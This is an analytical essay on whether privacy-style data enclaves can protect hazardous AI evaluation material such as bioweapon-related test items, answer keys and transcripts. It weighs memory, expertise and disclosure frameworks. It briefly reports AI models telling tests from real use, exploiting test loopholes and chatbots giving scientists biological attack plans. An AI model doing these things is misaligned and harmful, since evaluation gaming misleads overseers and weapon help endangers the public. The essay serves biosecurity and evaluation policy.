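# Why privacy-oriented data enclaves may not fit hazardous knowledge in AI evaluations

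## What data enclaves protect and what hazardous evaluation material contains

A data enclave is a controlled workplace, physical or remote, where approved researchers analyse confidential data they may not remove. In Britain it is more often called a trusted research environment. Statistical offices run enclaves for business and household records, and health bodies run them for patient files. For about two decades, both have let outside academics work on records that cannot be published.

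People who test AI models for dangerous abilities now face a similar problem. An evaluator writes questions to find out whether a model could help someone make a biological or chemical weapon, puts them to the model and reports the result. The questions, correct answers and model's replies may all be too dangerous to publish, but outsiders have good reason to check the work. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) note in the second *International AI Safety Report* that several companies released models in 2025 with extra safeguards because their own tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. They add that models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in the tests. A published score cannot show whether either happened, so someone has to read the questions and replies. An enclave seems to solve this problem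 because outside checkers could read the material there without taking any files out.

In computing, "enclave" can also mean a hardware enclave, a protected area of a processor that runs a program on data hidden even from the machine's operator. A data enclave guards against misuse by researchers who have permission to see the data. An evaluator could rent a server with a hardware enclave to hide test questions from the hosting company, but this would not limit what a researcher could learn by opening those questions on her screen.

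### One researcher's way through an enclave

A sociologist at a British university who wants the confidential version of Understanding Society, the UK's largest longitudinal household survey, has to go through SecureLab. This is the enclave of the UK Data Service, a national archive for social and economic data. According to the UK Data Service's *Apply to access non-ONS controlled data*, her project must serve the public good, and she needs either a degree with a good share of mathematics or statistics or three years' experience of quantitative research. Staff check that her proposal is complete, justifies its use of the data and offers a clear public benefit. They also review feasibility, ethics and method where they see a need. The data owner then decides, and usually approves the application.

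She also signs a contract with the University of Essex, the legal entity behind the service. A senior officer of her university countersigns it, accepting legal responsibility for her access. She then takes a course that, according to the UK Data Service's *Training requirements to access SecureLab*, covers the law, breaches and penalties, how to make statistical results safe to release, and how to use the system. The course qualifies her for a researcher status that lasts five years. Meanwhile, technicians check her computer, which must belong to her university.

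A researcher logs in with a password and a six-digit code that changes every 30 seconds on her phone. According to the UK Data Service's *UKDS SecureLab user guide* (2025), she then sees a notice that the service records the session, followed by an ordinary Windows desktop with Stata, R and Microsoft Office but no internet connection. The survey records are in a read-only folder, and she can view them for as long as her project lasts.

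The user cannot take a file out of the enclave, but other ways of getting data out depend on her good conduct. She may not run screen-capture software, write down anything from the screen or let a passer-by see it. Even mentioning a specific detail of the data in an email to the helpdesk counts as a breach, and the service suspends her account for it. No technical control enforces the rule against handwritten notes, and the guide states in its opening lines that the whole arrangement rests on trust.

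Once she has results, she writes them up inside SecureLab and requests their release. Two staff members check the text independently and aim to respond within five working days. Each table cell must describe at least 10 people, households or firms, or at least 30 if the data come from the tax authority. The largest single unit may not account for more than 43.75% of a total, because a dominant firm would otherwise be easy to identify. Residual plots that show individual data points cannot be released. The checkers want the finished paper with its explanations and will not release tables on their own, partly because each extra table makes it more likely that two harmless ones will identify someone when combined. They acknowledge that they cannot check for such combinations across separate releases.

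The project has an expiry date, and the service reminds the researcher about a month before it. After that date, the service keeps only her syntax files, the scripts she could use to rebuild the analysis. She leaves with a paper and whatever she remembers about the households in the data, though what she remembers is rarely useful to anyone.

### The Five Safes

The Five Safes is the usual checklist for arrangements like this one. Ritchie devised it at the UK Office for National Statistics (ONS), and the questions in the table below follow Ritchie's *The ‘Five Safes’*. The levels of control come from Green and Ritchie's *The Present and Future of the Five Safes Framework* (2023), which compares three ways of releasing the same dataset.

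| Dimension | Question | Open file on the internet | Download under licence | Secure facility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe projects | Is this an appropriate use of the data? | No control | Some: online application | High: people review the application |
| Safe people | Can the researchers be trusted to use the data properly? | No control | Some: a licence | High: compulsory training |
| Safe settings | Does the facility limit unauthorised use? | No control | Some: online guidance | High: isolated environment |
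| Safe outputs | Could the results give anyone away? | No control | No control | High: staff review every output |
| Safe data | Could the data themselves give anyone away? | Very high: full anonymisation | High: for example, little geographical detail | Minimal: direct identifiers removed |

In the Five Safes framework, "safe" is a matter of degree, and no dimension has to be at its maximum. For an open file, all the protection has to go into the data, because nobody controls anything else. An enclave can rely on its other controls instead. *Using the Five Safes*, a guide on the framework's website, explains that data in a trusted research environment can be very "unsafe", meaning highly detailed, while their use is safe overall.

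The history explains much of that last row. In the late 1990s academics were becoming interested in the business records that the ONS collected, but the records' legal status made access difficult. *Secure access to confidential data*, an account of the laboratory's first four years, dates the start of a considered strategy, with a security model as its first stage, to the end of 2002 and the opening of a pilot laboratory to January 2004. The ONS board received the proposal for the facility at the beginning of 2003, together with a framework of four dimensions: projects, people, settings and outputs.

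The framework originally had no "safe data" dimension because it described one particular laboratory, which existed to let researchers work on identified records. Nobody was proposing to make those records less identifiable, so the framework did not need a setting for it. The fifth dimension was added when the ONS wanted one scheme to describe all its statistical releases, including open files. Ritchie dates the addition to 2007, while Green and Ritchie say it was in place "by 2008". An American data enclave had already adopted the four safes in 2005. Ritchie and Green explain in *Frameworks, principles and accreditation in modern data management* that this is why models in the United States often still have four. The name "Five Safes" came from New Zealand in the early 2010s, which may be why a UK Data Service summary page places the development of the whole framework in that decade.

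An evaluator with a set of dangerous questions is in roughly the same position as the ONS in 2003. A test of dangerous knowledge often no longer works once that knowledge is removed, so most of the protection would have to come from the other four dimensions.

The Five Safes framework does not specify which threat its controls should address. Such a test could easily satisfy the checklist with an approved project, vetted people, a locked-down desktop and a reviewer checking what leaves, without anyone having identified the threat. Green and Ritchie insist that a control's value depends on the risk it is meant to manage, and they sharply criticise a UK government organisation for declaring itself "Five Safes compliant", a phrase they call meaningless. It therefore matters which risk the designers of these controls had in mind.

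### The threat behind the controls

The concern is re-identification, which means working out which person a supposedly anonymous record describes. Removing the name from a record does not prevent this, because the remaining details may match information known from elsewhere. SecureLab's business data provide a simple example. The ONS holds a table that links its own reference numbers for firms to their numbers on the public company register. Researchers are not allowed to have this table, because anyone can look up a company number on the register's website and find the firm's name. ONS staff will instead do the linking themselves and return a file without the company numbers.

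Health records raise the same worry on a larger scale. OpenSAFELY, a platform for research on the primary care records of over 58 million people in England, strips direct identifiers and replaces indirect ones with codes. The Bennett Institute's *The ‘Five Safes’ Framework and applying it to OpenSAFELY* still describes data this detailed as "inherently unsafe", because they could identify individuals. The minimum of 10 units in a cell addresses this risk, since a count of 3 in a small town may point to somebody, but it would make little sense against other threats.

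Data enclaves can also hold data that isn't personal. *Design choices for productive, secure, data-intensive research at scale in the cloud* (Arenas, Atkins and colleagues, 2019) includes commercially sensitive and government-sensitive data among the material its design should hold, which makes an enclave a more plausible place for test questions. But the threat it addresses is still that a file will leave the environment. Besides accidents and deliberate attacks, it covers the "workaround breach", in which a well-meaning researcher copies a dataset to her own device because the official route is inconvenient.

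A recent failure at UK Biobank shows how much the defence depends on stopping copies. UK Biobank holds volunteers' health data for medical research and gives approved researchers access through a cloud platform. In April 2026 it learned that sellers were offering participants' records on a Chinese consumer website. Times Higher Education's *UK Biobank access suspended after major health data breach* (2026) reported that 500,000 people were affected. UK Biobank's oversight committee (2026) traced three listings to research institutions with approved projects. In one case a postgraduate who was not registered on the project had used a colleague's login, and in another a temporary employee had done much the same. The platform had rules and some technical limits against downloading individual records, but nobody checked what researchers exported as results. UK Biobank closed the platform and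 promised not to reopen it until exports are checked, at first by hand.

The committee believes that nobody bought the data. The records carried no names, and the committee concedes that evidence about the risk of re-identification is limited, so it is unclear how much harm the listings could have done. Older copies are also a problem, because researchers could download much of the data outright until 2024. In comments published by the Science Media Centre, one critic pointed out that around 700 institutions had yet to confirm that they had deleted theirs. At every step, the data went astray as a file. Checking outputs is a sensible remedy because a file has to pass through the exit.

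### What an evaluation contains

An AI safety evaluation produces several sorts of material, and they do not all look like data in the sociologist's sense.

Hazardous evaluation material includes items, each a single question or task. An item may be a multiple-choice question about laboratory practice, a request to plan a procedure, or a long assignment in which the model uses software tools. The material also includes an answer key, which contains the reference answers or grading criteria. The key is a single letter for a multiple-choice question, but for an open question it may be a page written by a specialist, listing what a correct reply has to include and which mistakes should lose marks.

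Running the test generates transcripts, which record what the model was asked and what it produced. These can contain things that nobody on the evaluator's side wrote or expected, including a dangerous answer better than the one in the key, as well as many errors that only an expert would notice. The testers also have elicitation methods for getting the model's best performance, such as careful wording, extra tools, additional training, and ways of getting past its refusals. Readers need to know about these methods to judge whether a low score reflects a weak model or too little effort by the testers, but someone hoping to misuse the model would need the same information.

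The last kind of material is the scores, which evaluators publish most readily. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests, doesn't publish its test items, but it shows for each of 54 models how likely a single attempt is to break through the model's safeguards against helping with chemical weapons.

In *Information Hazards*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2011) defines an information hazard as a risk that arises when true information spreads, or might spread, and either causes harm or enables someone to cause it. This broad definition covers a patient's diagnosis as well as a weapon design, and Bostrom's examples even include film spoilers. Evaluations of dangerous abilities raise a narrower problem, better called "hazardous knowledge", meaning information that is dangerous because of what a reader learns to do rather than whom it describes.

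Some of Bostrom's distinctions suggest where that danger might lie in a test. A data hazard lies in specifics, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen, and a detailed answer key or a successful transcript could be one. An idea hazard is a general idea that may be enough to guide a suitably prepared person, so an item's wording can carry one even if the key stays locked away. An attention hazard arises when merely pointing to a potent possibility raises the risk, even when the facts are already public. Bostrom worried that defenders who concentrate on their worst vulnerabilities show attackers where to look, and a list of topics that specialists thought worth testing comes close to doing the same.

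Hazardous evaluation material is harder to catalogue safely than the data ordinary enclaves hold. The UK Data Service publishes a catalogue of its holdings so that researchers can find them, and Arenas and colleagues argue that research institutions have to be open about which datasets they hold and should assume that adversaries know. A catalogue entry for a household survey harms nobody, but an informative entry for a set of dangerous questions would reveal some of their content.

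### Danger to the public and damage to the test

Evaluators also keep test items private to prevent contamination, which occurs when test questions and their answers end up in a model's training data. Developers train language models on huge collections of text, much of it from the web. A model may reproduce answers it has seen in training, and its score then no longer measures what it can do. This problem affects tests of school arithmetic as much as tests of weapons knowledge. Contamination can make a model look more capable than it is or, on a test of safeguards, better behaved than it would be with fresh questions.

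The two reasons for keeping evaluation items private are easy to confuse. Gray Swan keeps its items private "so they stay out of training data" and gives no other reason at that point. But the benchmarks listed just below include tests of AI assistance with chemical and biological weapons, and one would expect the danger to the public to be a reason to keep those private too.

An enclave is close to ideal for preventing contamination, which happens only if the text of the questions, or something very near it, gets into a training set. A researcher who remembers the questions does no damage unless she writes them out and puts them where a developer might collect them. SecureLab's main controls restrict how text can leave. The desktop has no internet connection, no file leaves without a check, and two people read every output. These reviewers would need to look for leaked questions instead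 of small cells, which is if anything easier, since a computer can compare a draft paper with the list of questions.

Many leading models run only on their developers' servers, so testers have to send the questions out, which they cannot do from a desktop without internet access. This problem does not affect an outsider who only wants to check transcripts from a completed test.

Hazardous knowledge can leave an enclave without being copied. If the answer key explains how to do something terrible, a visitor who reads and understands it can leave with the explanation in memory, with no file for the two output checkers to inspect.

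## Why a reader's memory matters more for hazardous knowledge than for private records

A sociologist who studies households in SecureLab leaves with some memory of them. The service does little about this beyond holding her to her promise of confidentiality. It doesn't need to do more, because its staff withhold only facts about particular people and release general findings. Her paper may report that people who lose a job are more likely to move house. The staff would remove only a table cell that could reveal which family in a small town had moved after losing a job.

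The dangerous part of hazardous evaluation material is the general finding. Suppose an answer key explains why a certain kind of laboratory procedure usually fails and how to correct it. The explanation is dangerous because it holds in any laboratory and for any reader. It describes no person, so a rule against identifying anyone would let it through.

A reader can remember the explanation after she leaves the enclave, so closing her account when her project expires does not take it back. The knowledge is released when she reads the text, and later controls mainly stop her from copying it.

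This argument faces serious objections, some of which are partly right. Before considering them, it helps to understand an exact definition from privacy research that separates particular facts from general ones.

### What differential privacy protects

Differential privacy is a mathematical standard for releasing results from confidential data. Dwork (2011), in *The Promise of Differential Privacy*, describes it as a promise to the people in a dataset that taking part in a study will not affect them, whatever else anyone knows or later finds out. A procedure M meets the standard if

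Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S]

for every pair of datasets D and D′ that differ in at most one row, and for every set of results S.

Each row holds one person's record, so D might include Mary's record while D′ is the same dataset without it. M takes a dataset and returns a randomized answer, such as a count plus a small random number. S is any group of answers that M could give, for example "a count above 400". Pr is the probability that M's answer falls in S. The data are fixed, so this probability comes only from M's random choices.

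The data's keeper chooses the value of the remaining symbol, ε. One person's record may change the probability of any result by at most a factor of e^ε. If ε is 0.1, that factor is about 1.11, so a result with a 50% probability without Mary's record could have a probability of at most about 55% with it. If ε is 1, the factor is about 2.7, a much weaker guarantee.

An old survey technique satisfies the definition. To estimate how many people have broken a certain law, a researcher asks each respondent to toss a coin in private. If it lands tails, the respondent answers truthfully. If it lands heads, she tosses again and says "yes" for heads and "no" for tails, whatever the truth. Someone who broke the law says "yes" with probability 3/4, and someone who did not says it with probability 1/4. The ratio of these probabilities is 3, so ε is the natural logarithm of 3, or about 1.1.

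Because of the coin, no single "yes" proves much about the person who gave it, but the researcher can still estimate the shares for the whole group fairly accurately. If p is the true share of lawbreakers, the expected share of "yes" answers is 1/4 + p/2. When 40% of 10,000 respondents say "yes", she can estimate that 30% broke the law, and she will rarely be wrong by more than two percentage points.

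Dwork uses a parable about smoking to explain why this is the right place to draw the line. A study finds that smoking causes cancer, so Mary, who smokes, has to pay higher insurance premiums. The study has harmed her, but it would have harmed her just as much without her participation, because the insurer needs only the general finding and the fact that she smokes. Differential privacy does not count this as a breach. It aims to ensure that the study harms Mary only through its conclusions, which may also help her by persuading her to quit.

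Dwork needs such a line because in data analysis the analyst and the adversary are the same party. Encryption can keep a message from an eavesdropper while the intended recipient reads it. A statistical office can't separate the two this way, because the researcher it wants to inform is also the person who might misuse the data, so it has to separate the useful part of what she learns from the harmful part. This is feasible for a medical study, where the useful part concerns smokers in general and the harmful part concerns one individual, Mary.

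Like a reader of private records, an outside checker of a test of hazardous knowledge has to see sensitive material to do her work, but she can't separate what she needs to know from what could do harm. To judge whether a model's reply about a laboratory procedure is correct, for example, she has to understand the correct procedure.

One can still try to apply the definition to a test by treating each of its 300 items as a row. With ε at 0.1, no single item could change the probability of any result by more than a factor of 1.11. But if 40 of the items depend on the same underlying lesson, removing them all means applying the inequality 40 times, and the limit rises to a factor of e^4, or about 55. That limit is so loose that the results could reveal the lesson clearly. Under the definition, the lesson would have the same status as the finding about smoking.

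A lesson that appears in only one item would be safer, because differential privacy has to hide the influence of any single row, but it would also be hidden from the checker. Dwork notes that the definition rules out direct viewing of raw data. If a result is impossible for one dataset, it must also be impossible for any dataset that differs by one row and, by repeating that step, for every other dataset. Showing someone the file breaks this rule because only that file could have produced what she sees.

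An enclave like SecureLab does not satisfy differential privacy, because its users see individual records. Dwork offers differential privacy as a way to do without "data clean rooms". Both approaches allow general findings to be released, and the enclave's checkers apply this principle by hand.

### Two readers compared

One researcher might work through a survey of 100,000 people and remember five of the records, or 0.005% of them. Another might read a test of 300 items and remember one, or 0.33%. That item might solve the problem that would otherwise have stopped someone from making a weapon.

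The second reader has kept about 67 times as large a share of her material, but the share hardly matters. The first reader can harm at most five of the 100,000 people surveyed, and only if she can tell who they are. If she had a 2% chance of recognising each of them, the expected number of people she could expose would be 0.1. To do harm on a large scale, she would need to remember far more records than a person can, so copying is the main threat to private data. The listings of UK Biobank records were alarming because a file can hold the details of half a million volunteers.

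For the second reader, the number of people in danger does not depend on how many items she remembers, so it makes little difference that she has forgotten the other 299. The potential victims are not in the dataset, so removing names from it cannot protect them.

These numbers are invented, and the example depends on the remembered question being decisive. Most questions in a real test are probably far from decisive, and a reader who remembers one of those has gained little. If three of the 300 were decisive and she remembered one at random, the chance that it was one of the three would be 1%. But people do not remember at random, and a specialist is more likely to remember the question that surprised her, which is also the one most likely to have taught her something.

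The comparison suggests counting exposures instead, where an exposure is one person reading one hazardous item. Five people who each read all 300 items in the test would account for 1,500 exposures. Privacy researchers keep a running total of ε because privacy losses add up over many analyses. A count of exposures is much cruder because it gives a dull item the same weight as a decisive one, but it at least goes up each time somebody learns something.

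### Knowledge cannot be returned

The owner of a stray file can look for it. UK Biobank could trace the listings to particular institutions, and it can ask every institution with an old copy to confirm deletion, even if the answers come slowly. A reader cannot confirm that she has forgotten what she read, because she cannot make herself forget it when told to, even if she sincerely wants to comply.

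A contract can limit what a reader says and does, and a court can punish her for breaking it, but neither can make her forget what she read. Misuse would also be hard to trace, because a remembered technique looks like the reader's own expertise, unlike a copied table, which may match the original line by line.

American export law already treats showing controlled technology to a foreign person as a way of exporting it. The Bureau of Industry and Security, part of the US Commerce Department, controls exports of goods and technology that have both military and civilian uses. Its *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*, as the text stood in April 2026, counts releasing controlled technology to a foreign person inside the United States as an export, usually called a "deemed export". A release can happen through conversation, written exchange, or "visual or other inspection" that reveals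 the technology.

Under US export regulations, a foreign engineer who reads a controlled specification at a desk in Ohio has received an export, even if she copies nothing and stays in the country. The regulations treat this as an export to the country of her most recent citizenship or permanent residency. *Deemed Export*, staff guidance from the SLAC particle physics laboratory in California, lists reading specifications and plans as examples of visual inspection. The rule is also familiar in the life sciences, since the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Deemed Exports* names universities and biochemical firms among the typical users of deemed export licences.

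The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revisions to Definitions in the Export Administration Regulations* (2016) explains that inspecting an item is a release only if the inspection reveals the technology. A brief look does not necessarily do so, and merely potential access is not a release. An enclave's log of opened files is a weaker measure by this standard, since it records only that a user could have learned something.

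US export regulators have also considered knowledge that people carry in their heads. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Important EAR terms and principles* (2014) counted applying "personal knowledge or technical experience acquired in the United States" abroad as a release of technology. In 2015 the bureau proposed limiting this to cases where using the knowledge reveals technology to foreigners. It dropped the clause the following year because it judged that the rules on inspection and exchanges already covered those cases.

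These rules support the claim that a person can receive technology by reading about it, but they would not make a good access policy for test items. They depend on nationality, so an American citizen may read the same specification without a licence, whatever she intends to do with it. They also exempt published information, the results of fundamental research and the content of ordinary university courses, so they might largely exclude a test based on the open literature. But the regulators do require a licence before the foreign engineer reads the document, when control can still be effective.

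### What the testers kept to themselves

In the summer of 2025, the Stanford microbiologist David Relman tested an AI company's chatbot before its release. According to The New York Times' *AI bots told scientists how to make biological weapons* (2026), the chatbot gave him a plan for a biological attack, including answers to questions he had not thought to ask. Relman described the episode to the newspaper but asked it not to print the pathogen's name or certain other details that might give someone ideas. He also declined to name the company, citing a confidentiality agreement.

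Kevin Esvelt, a genetic engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, gave the newspaper some of his conversations with several chatbots but withheld others he considered too dangerous to share.

Neither man was working in anything like an enclave. An enclave could usefully have kept Relman's transcripts off his own computer, but it could not have erased what he remembered. His own judgement and the newspaper's willingness to respect it kept the details out of print.

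The New York Times showed the transcripts it had received to seven experts in virology and biosecurity. One of them, Moritz Hanke of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, found some of the proposed strategies creative and realistic. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google replied that the conversations were not detailed enough to let anyone cause harm, and a Google spokesperson said its own biologists had judged the Gemini conversations harmless and based on public information. Esvelt risked nothing by sharing the transcripts if the companies are right, but if they are wrong, public safety depended for a while on the discretion of people the newspaper had picked.

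The New York Times reports no harm from any of this, but the scientists it interviewed are a poor sample for judging how discreet testers are in general. They spoke to a reporter partly because they hoped publicity would make the companies more careful, and they had thought hard about what to leave out. A tester who had told a friend too much would not appear in the article. The accounts show that the protection depended on individuals, but not how often it fails. The chance of at least one failure must still grow with the number of readers.

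### Researchers who recognise someone

A reader's memory matters for private records too, so the contrast with hazardous knowledge may be too sharp. A researcher in a privacy enclave may realise that a record describes her neighbour, a colleague or a former employer. Statisticians call this spontaneous recognition, and data owners worry that she will mention it to somebody. A mistaken identification can damage trust as much as a correct one.

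Ritchie's *Spontaneous recognition* argues that the phenomenon poses no meaningful risk to confidentiality and that fear of it has led to excessive restrictions, especially on business data. The objection can be answered without going that far. A researcher who learns of a neighbour's psychiatric diagnosis could seriously harm that neighbour, but she can recognise only people she knows, and the next user would not recognise the person in the same record. Someone looking for a particular person's file could not count on coming across it by accident.

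The usefulness of a remembered laboratory technique does not depend on whom the reader knows. Anyone with the means can apply it, and the reader can pass it on to someone who has never heard of the test. Still, the difference between hazardous knowledge and private records is one of degree. Some private facts, such as a head of state's illness, could affect millions of people, and many test items would be of no use to anyone.

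If Ritchie is right, enclaves have managed without much defence against memory because private records rarely call for one. Their past success would then be weak evidence of how well they would protect material that leaks mainly through readers' memories.

### Remembering the gist

People tend to remember the gist of what they read longer than the details. Someone who reads an answer key might remember it roughly but soon forget the quantities, the order of the steps and the exceptions. Dangerous procedures presumably depend on these details, so forgetting them should provide some protection.

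An enclave that prevents copying protects some hazardous material, such as a genetic sequence of several thousand letters or a long computer program, because nobody memorizes content of that length.

Forgetting protects private records much more than it protects hazardous knowledge. The gist of a household record might be "a couple with two children and a lot of debt", which fits thousands of families. It would take the details to identify this one. With an answer key, a reader could remember for the rest of her life that one of four approaches works and the other three waste a year. That gist is close to what Bostrom calls an idea hazard, because a suitably prepared person who knows which approach works may be able to find many of the missing details in published papers.

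The protection also weakens as readers spend more time with the material. A SecureLab user can view her records for as long as her project lasts. With the same access, a determined reader could memorise a hundred-line answer, which is much shorter than the parts actors learn, in twenty visits by learning five lines on each.

An experiment could safely measure how much a specialist remembers after a single honest reading. Researchers could give specialists harmless protocols of similar length and difficulty, then test their recall after a week and again after six months. They would need to score recall of the main idea separately from recall of the details, because an average would hide the difference between the two. Without such data, an access plan that relied on readers forgetting would be based on a guess.

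### Skill that instructions do not convey

A reader who remembers an answer key perfectly may still be unable to use it, because the work may also require tacit knowledge. This is skill gained by practice that written instructions do not convey, such as recognising by eye that cells are unhealthy or keeping a sample free of contamination. Gustavo Palacios, a virologist at Mount Sinai in New York, told The New York Times that a virus is like a fine Swiss watch, and that he doubted an amateur could take one apart and put it back together.

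The best evidence on this comes from a laboratory trial in Cambridge, Massachusetts. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience and gave them up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. They randomly assigned 76 people to use ordinary internet resources and 77 to use those resources plus the leading AI models of the time, without some of the usual safeguards. Participants had to work out without human guidance how to do five tasks that together resembled producing a virus from its known genetic sequence, with a harmless virus standing in for a dangerous one.

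Four of the 77 people with AI models (5.2%) completed the core sequence of three tasks, compared with five of the 76 without them (6.6%). Chance could easily produce a difference this small. The group with AI did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks. The largest gap was in growing cells, where 68.8% of the group with AI succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the group without it, but this fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance.

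With so few successes, the main comparison could have missed a substantial effect. The researchers had expected 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group to finish. They calculate that, at the success rates they saw, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success. They therefore pooled the results of all the tasks in an analysis they had not planned. They estimated that AI access multiplies the chance of success on a typical task by about 1.4 (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62). That range includes both a modest reduction and a more than twofold increase.

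The trial measured uplift, which is how much using an AI model improves a person's performance on a task. It did not test what people gain from reading evaluation material. Some differences between the two situations would make the gain from reading larger than the measured uplift, and others would make it smaller.

The participants could consult their sources at the bench, while someone who has left an enclave has to rely on memory, so in that respect the trial should overstate what a reader could do. But the participants' sources were often wrong. Joe Torres, one of the trial's senior authors, says in Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* that the models often gave answers that "looked plausible but were wrong". Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who collected oral histories of Cold War bioweapons programmes, says in the same article that a user who needs a model's help cannot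 tell when its advice is bad. An answer key can fill that gap because it is a specialist's account of what is correct and which mistakes matter. A novice with the key might therefore do better than a novice with a chatbot, but the trial cannot show by how much.

The results also suggest that tacit knowledge is a less consistent barrier than the objection implies. Hong and colleagues expected cell culture to be difficult because people traditionally learn it from a mentor, yet more than half of the novices without AI managed it. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, which fits the idea that demonstrations convey what text cannot. This is reassuring about answer keys, which are mostly text, but anyone who remembers an answer key can watch the same videos.

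Nine novices completed the core sequence without a teacher, and Luca Righetti, another senior author, thinks this should not be dismissed. But the organisers supplied the laboratory and materials, made some tasks easier than their real equivalents, and did not ask anyone to carry out a single project from start to finish.

The models in the trial date from mid-2025. By May 2026, Torres thought newer ones seemed less prone to plausible errors, and the team planned a follow-up for later that year. Better models matter to human readers of test material mainly because they produce more accurate transcripts, so a checker may learn more from a 2026 transcript than from one of the same test a year earlier.

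The objection is therefore a good response to the fear that a complete novice could read a test and then be able to make a weapon. Most of the novices in the trial failed even with far more help than a memory could give them. But the objection does little to address the risk from readers who already have the practical skills, as people who check this kind of test often will.

### Readers who are already experts

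Those who favor wide access for specialists can reply that specialists would learn little. A virologist already has the training to misuse her knowledge, and one more answer key would hardly change that.

This is probably true of much of what she would read, but the hardest tests include many questions that experts get wrong. Hindustan Times describes the Virology Capabilities Test, written by the non-profit SecureBio, which has 322 questions about experiments that have gone wrong. About three dozen leading experts each took part of the test and scored 22% on average, while the latest AI models score between 55% and 61%. Some of this gap may reflect strict marking, and solving a laboratory puzzle is far from building a weapon. Still, a typical expert who saw the answers to such a test would find many that she had not known. Relman, who has advised the US government on biological threats,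 was surprised by what the chatbot told him.

Several specialists worry more about skilled people than about novices. Cassidy Nelson of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, says that people with advanced degrees in biology may be more likely to benefit from AI help. Jens Kuhn, a bioweapons expert, told The New York Times that experienced actors often struggle less with making a virus than with turning it into a weapon. Kuhn said some of the chatbots' logistical suggestions could help skilled biologists refine their plans. But Anthropic found that although its models helped PhD-level biologists work faster and write better protocols, every protocol still contained a critical error.

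Expertise reduces how much of an item is new to a reader but increases her ability to use it. Multiplying the two gives a rough measure of their combined effect, leaving aside intentions, which are harmless for nearly all readers. For a novice, 90% might be new but her ability only 1 in 100, which gives 0.009. For a specialist in the exact field, 10% might be new and her ability 1 in 2, which gives 0.05. For a skilled biologist from a neighbouring field, 60% might be new and her ability 3 in 10, which gives 0.18.

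The most dangerous reader is plausibly one who has good laboratory skills but does not yet know the answer, though the figures are guesses and other guesses could put the specialist first. A broad test makes such readers common, because an expert on one group of pathogens has the skills but does not specialize in what most of the other questions cover.

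## Sorting evaluation material by what a reader would learn

A skilled biologist who does not yet know the answers probably has the most to gain from reading a test of hazardous knowledge, but some parts would help her more than others. A page explaining which of four approaches works could save her a year, while the number of questions would not help her. Restricting the question count along with that page would make the test harder to check without making anyone safer, so an evaluator has to decide which parts to restrict.

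Sorting evaluation material by what a reader would learn works better than sorting it by subject. A routine question about keeping cells alive may contain the one technique a reader was missing, while the answer to a question about a notorious pathogen may be in every textbook.

### Four questions for each part of a test

The evaluator should state in one sentence what a capable reader could do after reading the material that she could not do before, such as "she could rescue a failed procedure without asking a specialist". If the evaluator cannot think of such an ability, the material needs no restriction on safety grounds. The evaluator may still keep it private to prevent contamination, but should record that as a separate reason.

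**Is it already public?** This question helps gauge how much a restriction would achieve, which is little if the same page is in every university library. But even if every fact in an answer key is in a journal somewhere, the key may be the only source that settles which of several conflicting accounts is right. Published material can also be harmful. Atanda, Nicotra and colleagues (2025), in *Living Framework and Guidelines for Information Disclosure in Biosecurity*, note that al-Qaeda started an anthrax programme in 2001 using methods from peer-reviewed journals, though it never managed the large-scale release it had planned.

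**Could a reader learn something dangerous from one item, or only from the whole set?** If one item is dangerous by itself, the evaluator can restrict it and publish the rest. If the danger comes only from the whole set, publishing a few examples does no harm, but publishing the full collection might.

**How long will the material stay dangerous?** A sound laboratory technique stays useful for decades, but a trick for getting past a model's refusals may stop working within weeks, once the developer fixes the weakness. Each restriction therefore needs a review date.

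The table gives typical answers, which a particular test may well not fit.

| Material | What a reader learns | Already public? | One item or the set? | How long dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Items | Which problems specialists think important; sometimes the candidate solutions | Topics usually, exact problems less often | Mostly the set | Years |
| Answer keys | Which solution works and which mistakes matter | Often only as scattered facts | One may be enough | Years or decades |
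| Transcripts | Whatever the model produced, right or wrong | Unknown until someone reads them | One may be enough | Years, where the content is correct |
| Elicitation methods | How to get more out of a model, including past its refusals | General approaches yes, working details less often | One may be enough | Until the developer fixes the weakness; longer for models that people can download |
| Scores | How able a model is and how well its safeguards hold | Often, for released models | Neither, unless broken down by topic | Months |

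### Judging severity

The four questions do not settle how much danger is too much. The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), which advises the US government on biological research that others could misuse, offered criteria for this after a dispute over two bird flu papers. NSABB's *Attributes of Highly Pathogenic Avian Influenza H5N1 Research* (2012) lists four attributes that may justify changing what scientists publish, when they publish it or who receives it:

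1. The research produces a virus that spreads more easily, causes worse disease or has some comparable property, and so could do substantial harm to human or animal populations.
2. The harm could come in the near term.
3. Countermeasures are unavailable, limited or vulnerable.
4. Misuse would require little or no further information, and only expertise, technology and materials that are readily accessible.

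An evaluation item doesn't produce a virus, so almost every item would lack the first attribute if it were read literally. A workable adaptation is to ask whether the ability in the evaluator's one-sentence answer could contribute to harm on that scale. The attributes about timing and countermeasures apply unchanged. The availability of countermeasures can also be a reason to lift restrictions later, since the board thought it might be right to delay releasing a finding until they were widely available.

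Ease of misuse, the fourth attribute, separates evaluation items best. After reading an answer that explains why one procedure fails, the reader still needs a laboratory, materials and the rest of the necessary knowledge, so that answer alone hardly meets the attribute. Three hundred such answers covering a project from start to finish might come close.

NSABB did not require all four attributes. One could be decisive, for example if the potential harm were so great that it hardly mattered how soon it might occur. This leaves a lot to judgement, and the board's members split 12 to 6 over one of the two papers. Two evaluators can apply the same attributes to the same item and disagree in good faith, so they should record their reasons as well as their verdicts.

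Atanda and colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, developed a framework that uses two forms to guide this kind of judgement. A project's leader completes Part I with the proposal. Its 10 questions usually take less than half an hour and cover what hazardous information the project might generate, who could exploit it and how much harm they could do, and what benefits the world would lose if the researchers withheld it. Part II has 16 questions and takes about an hour. It is due within eight weeks of the project's start, and no later than its midpoint. The leader repeats both forms at the end of the project to catch unexpected hazards.

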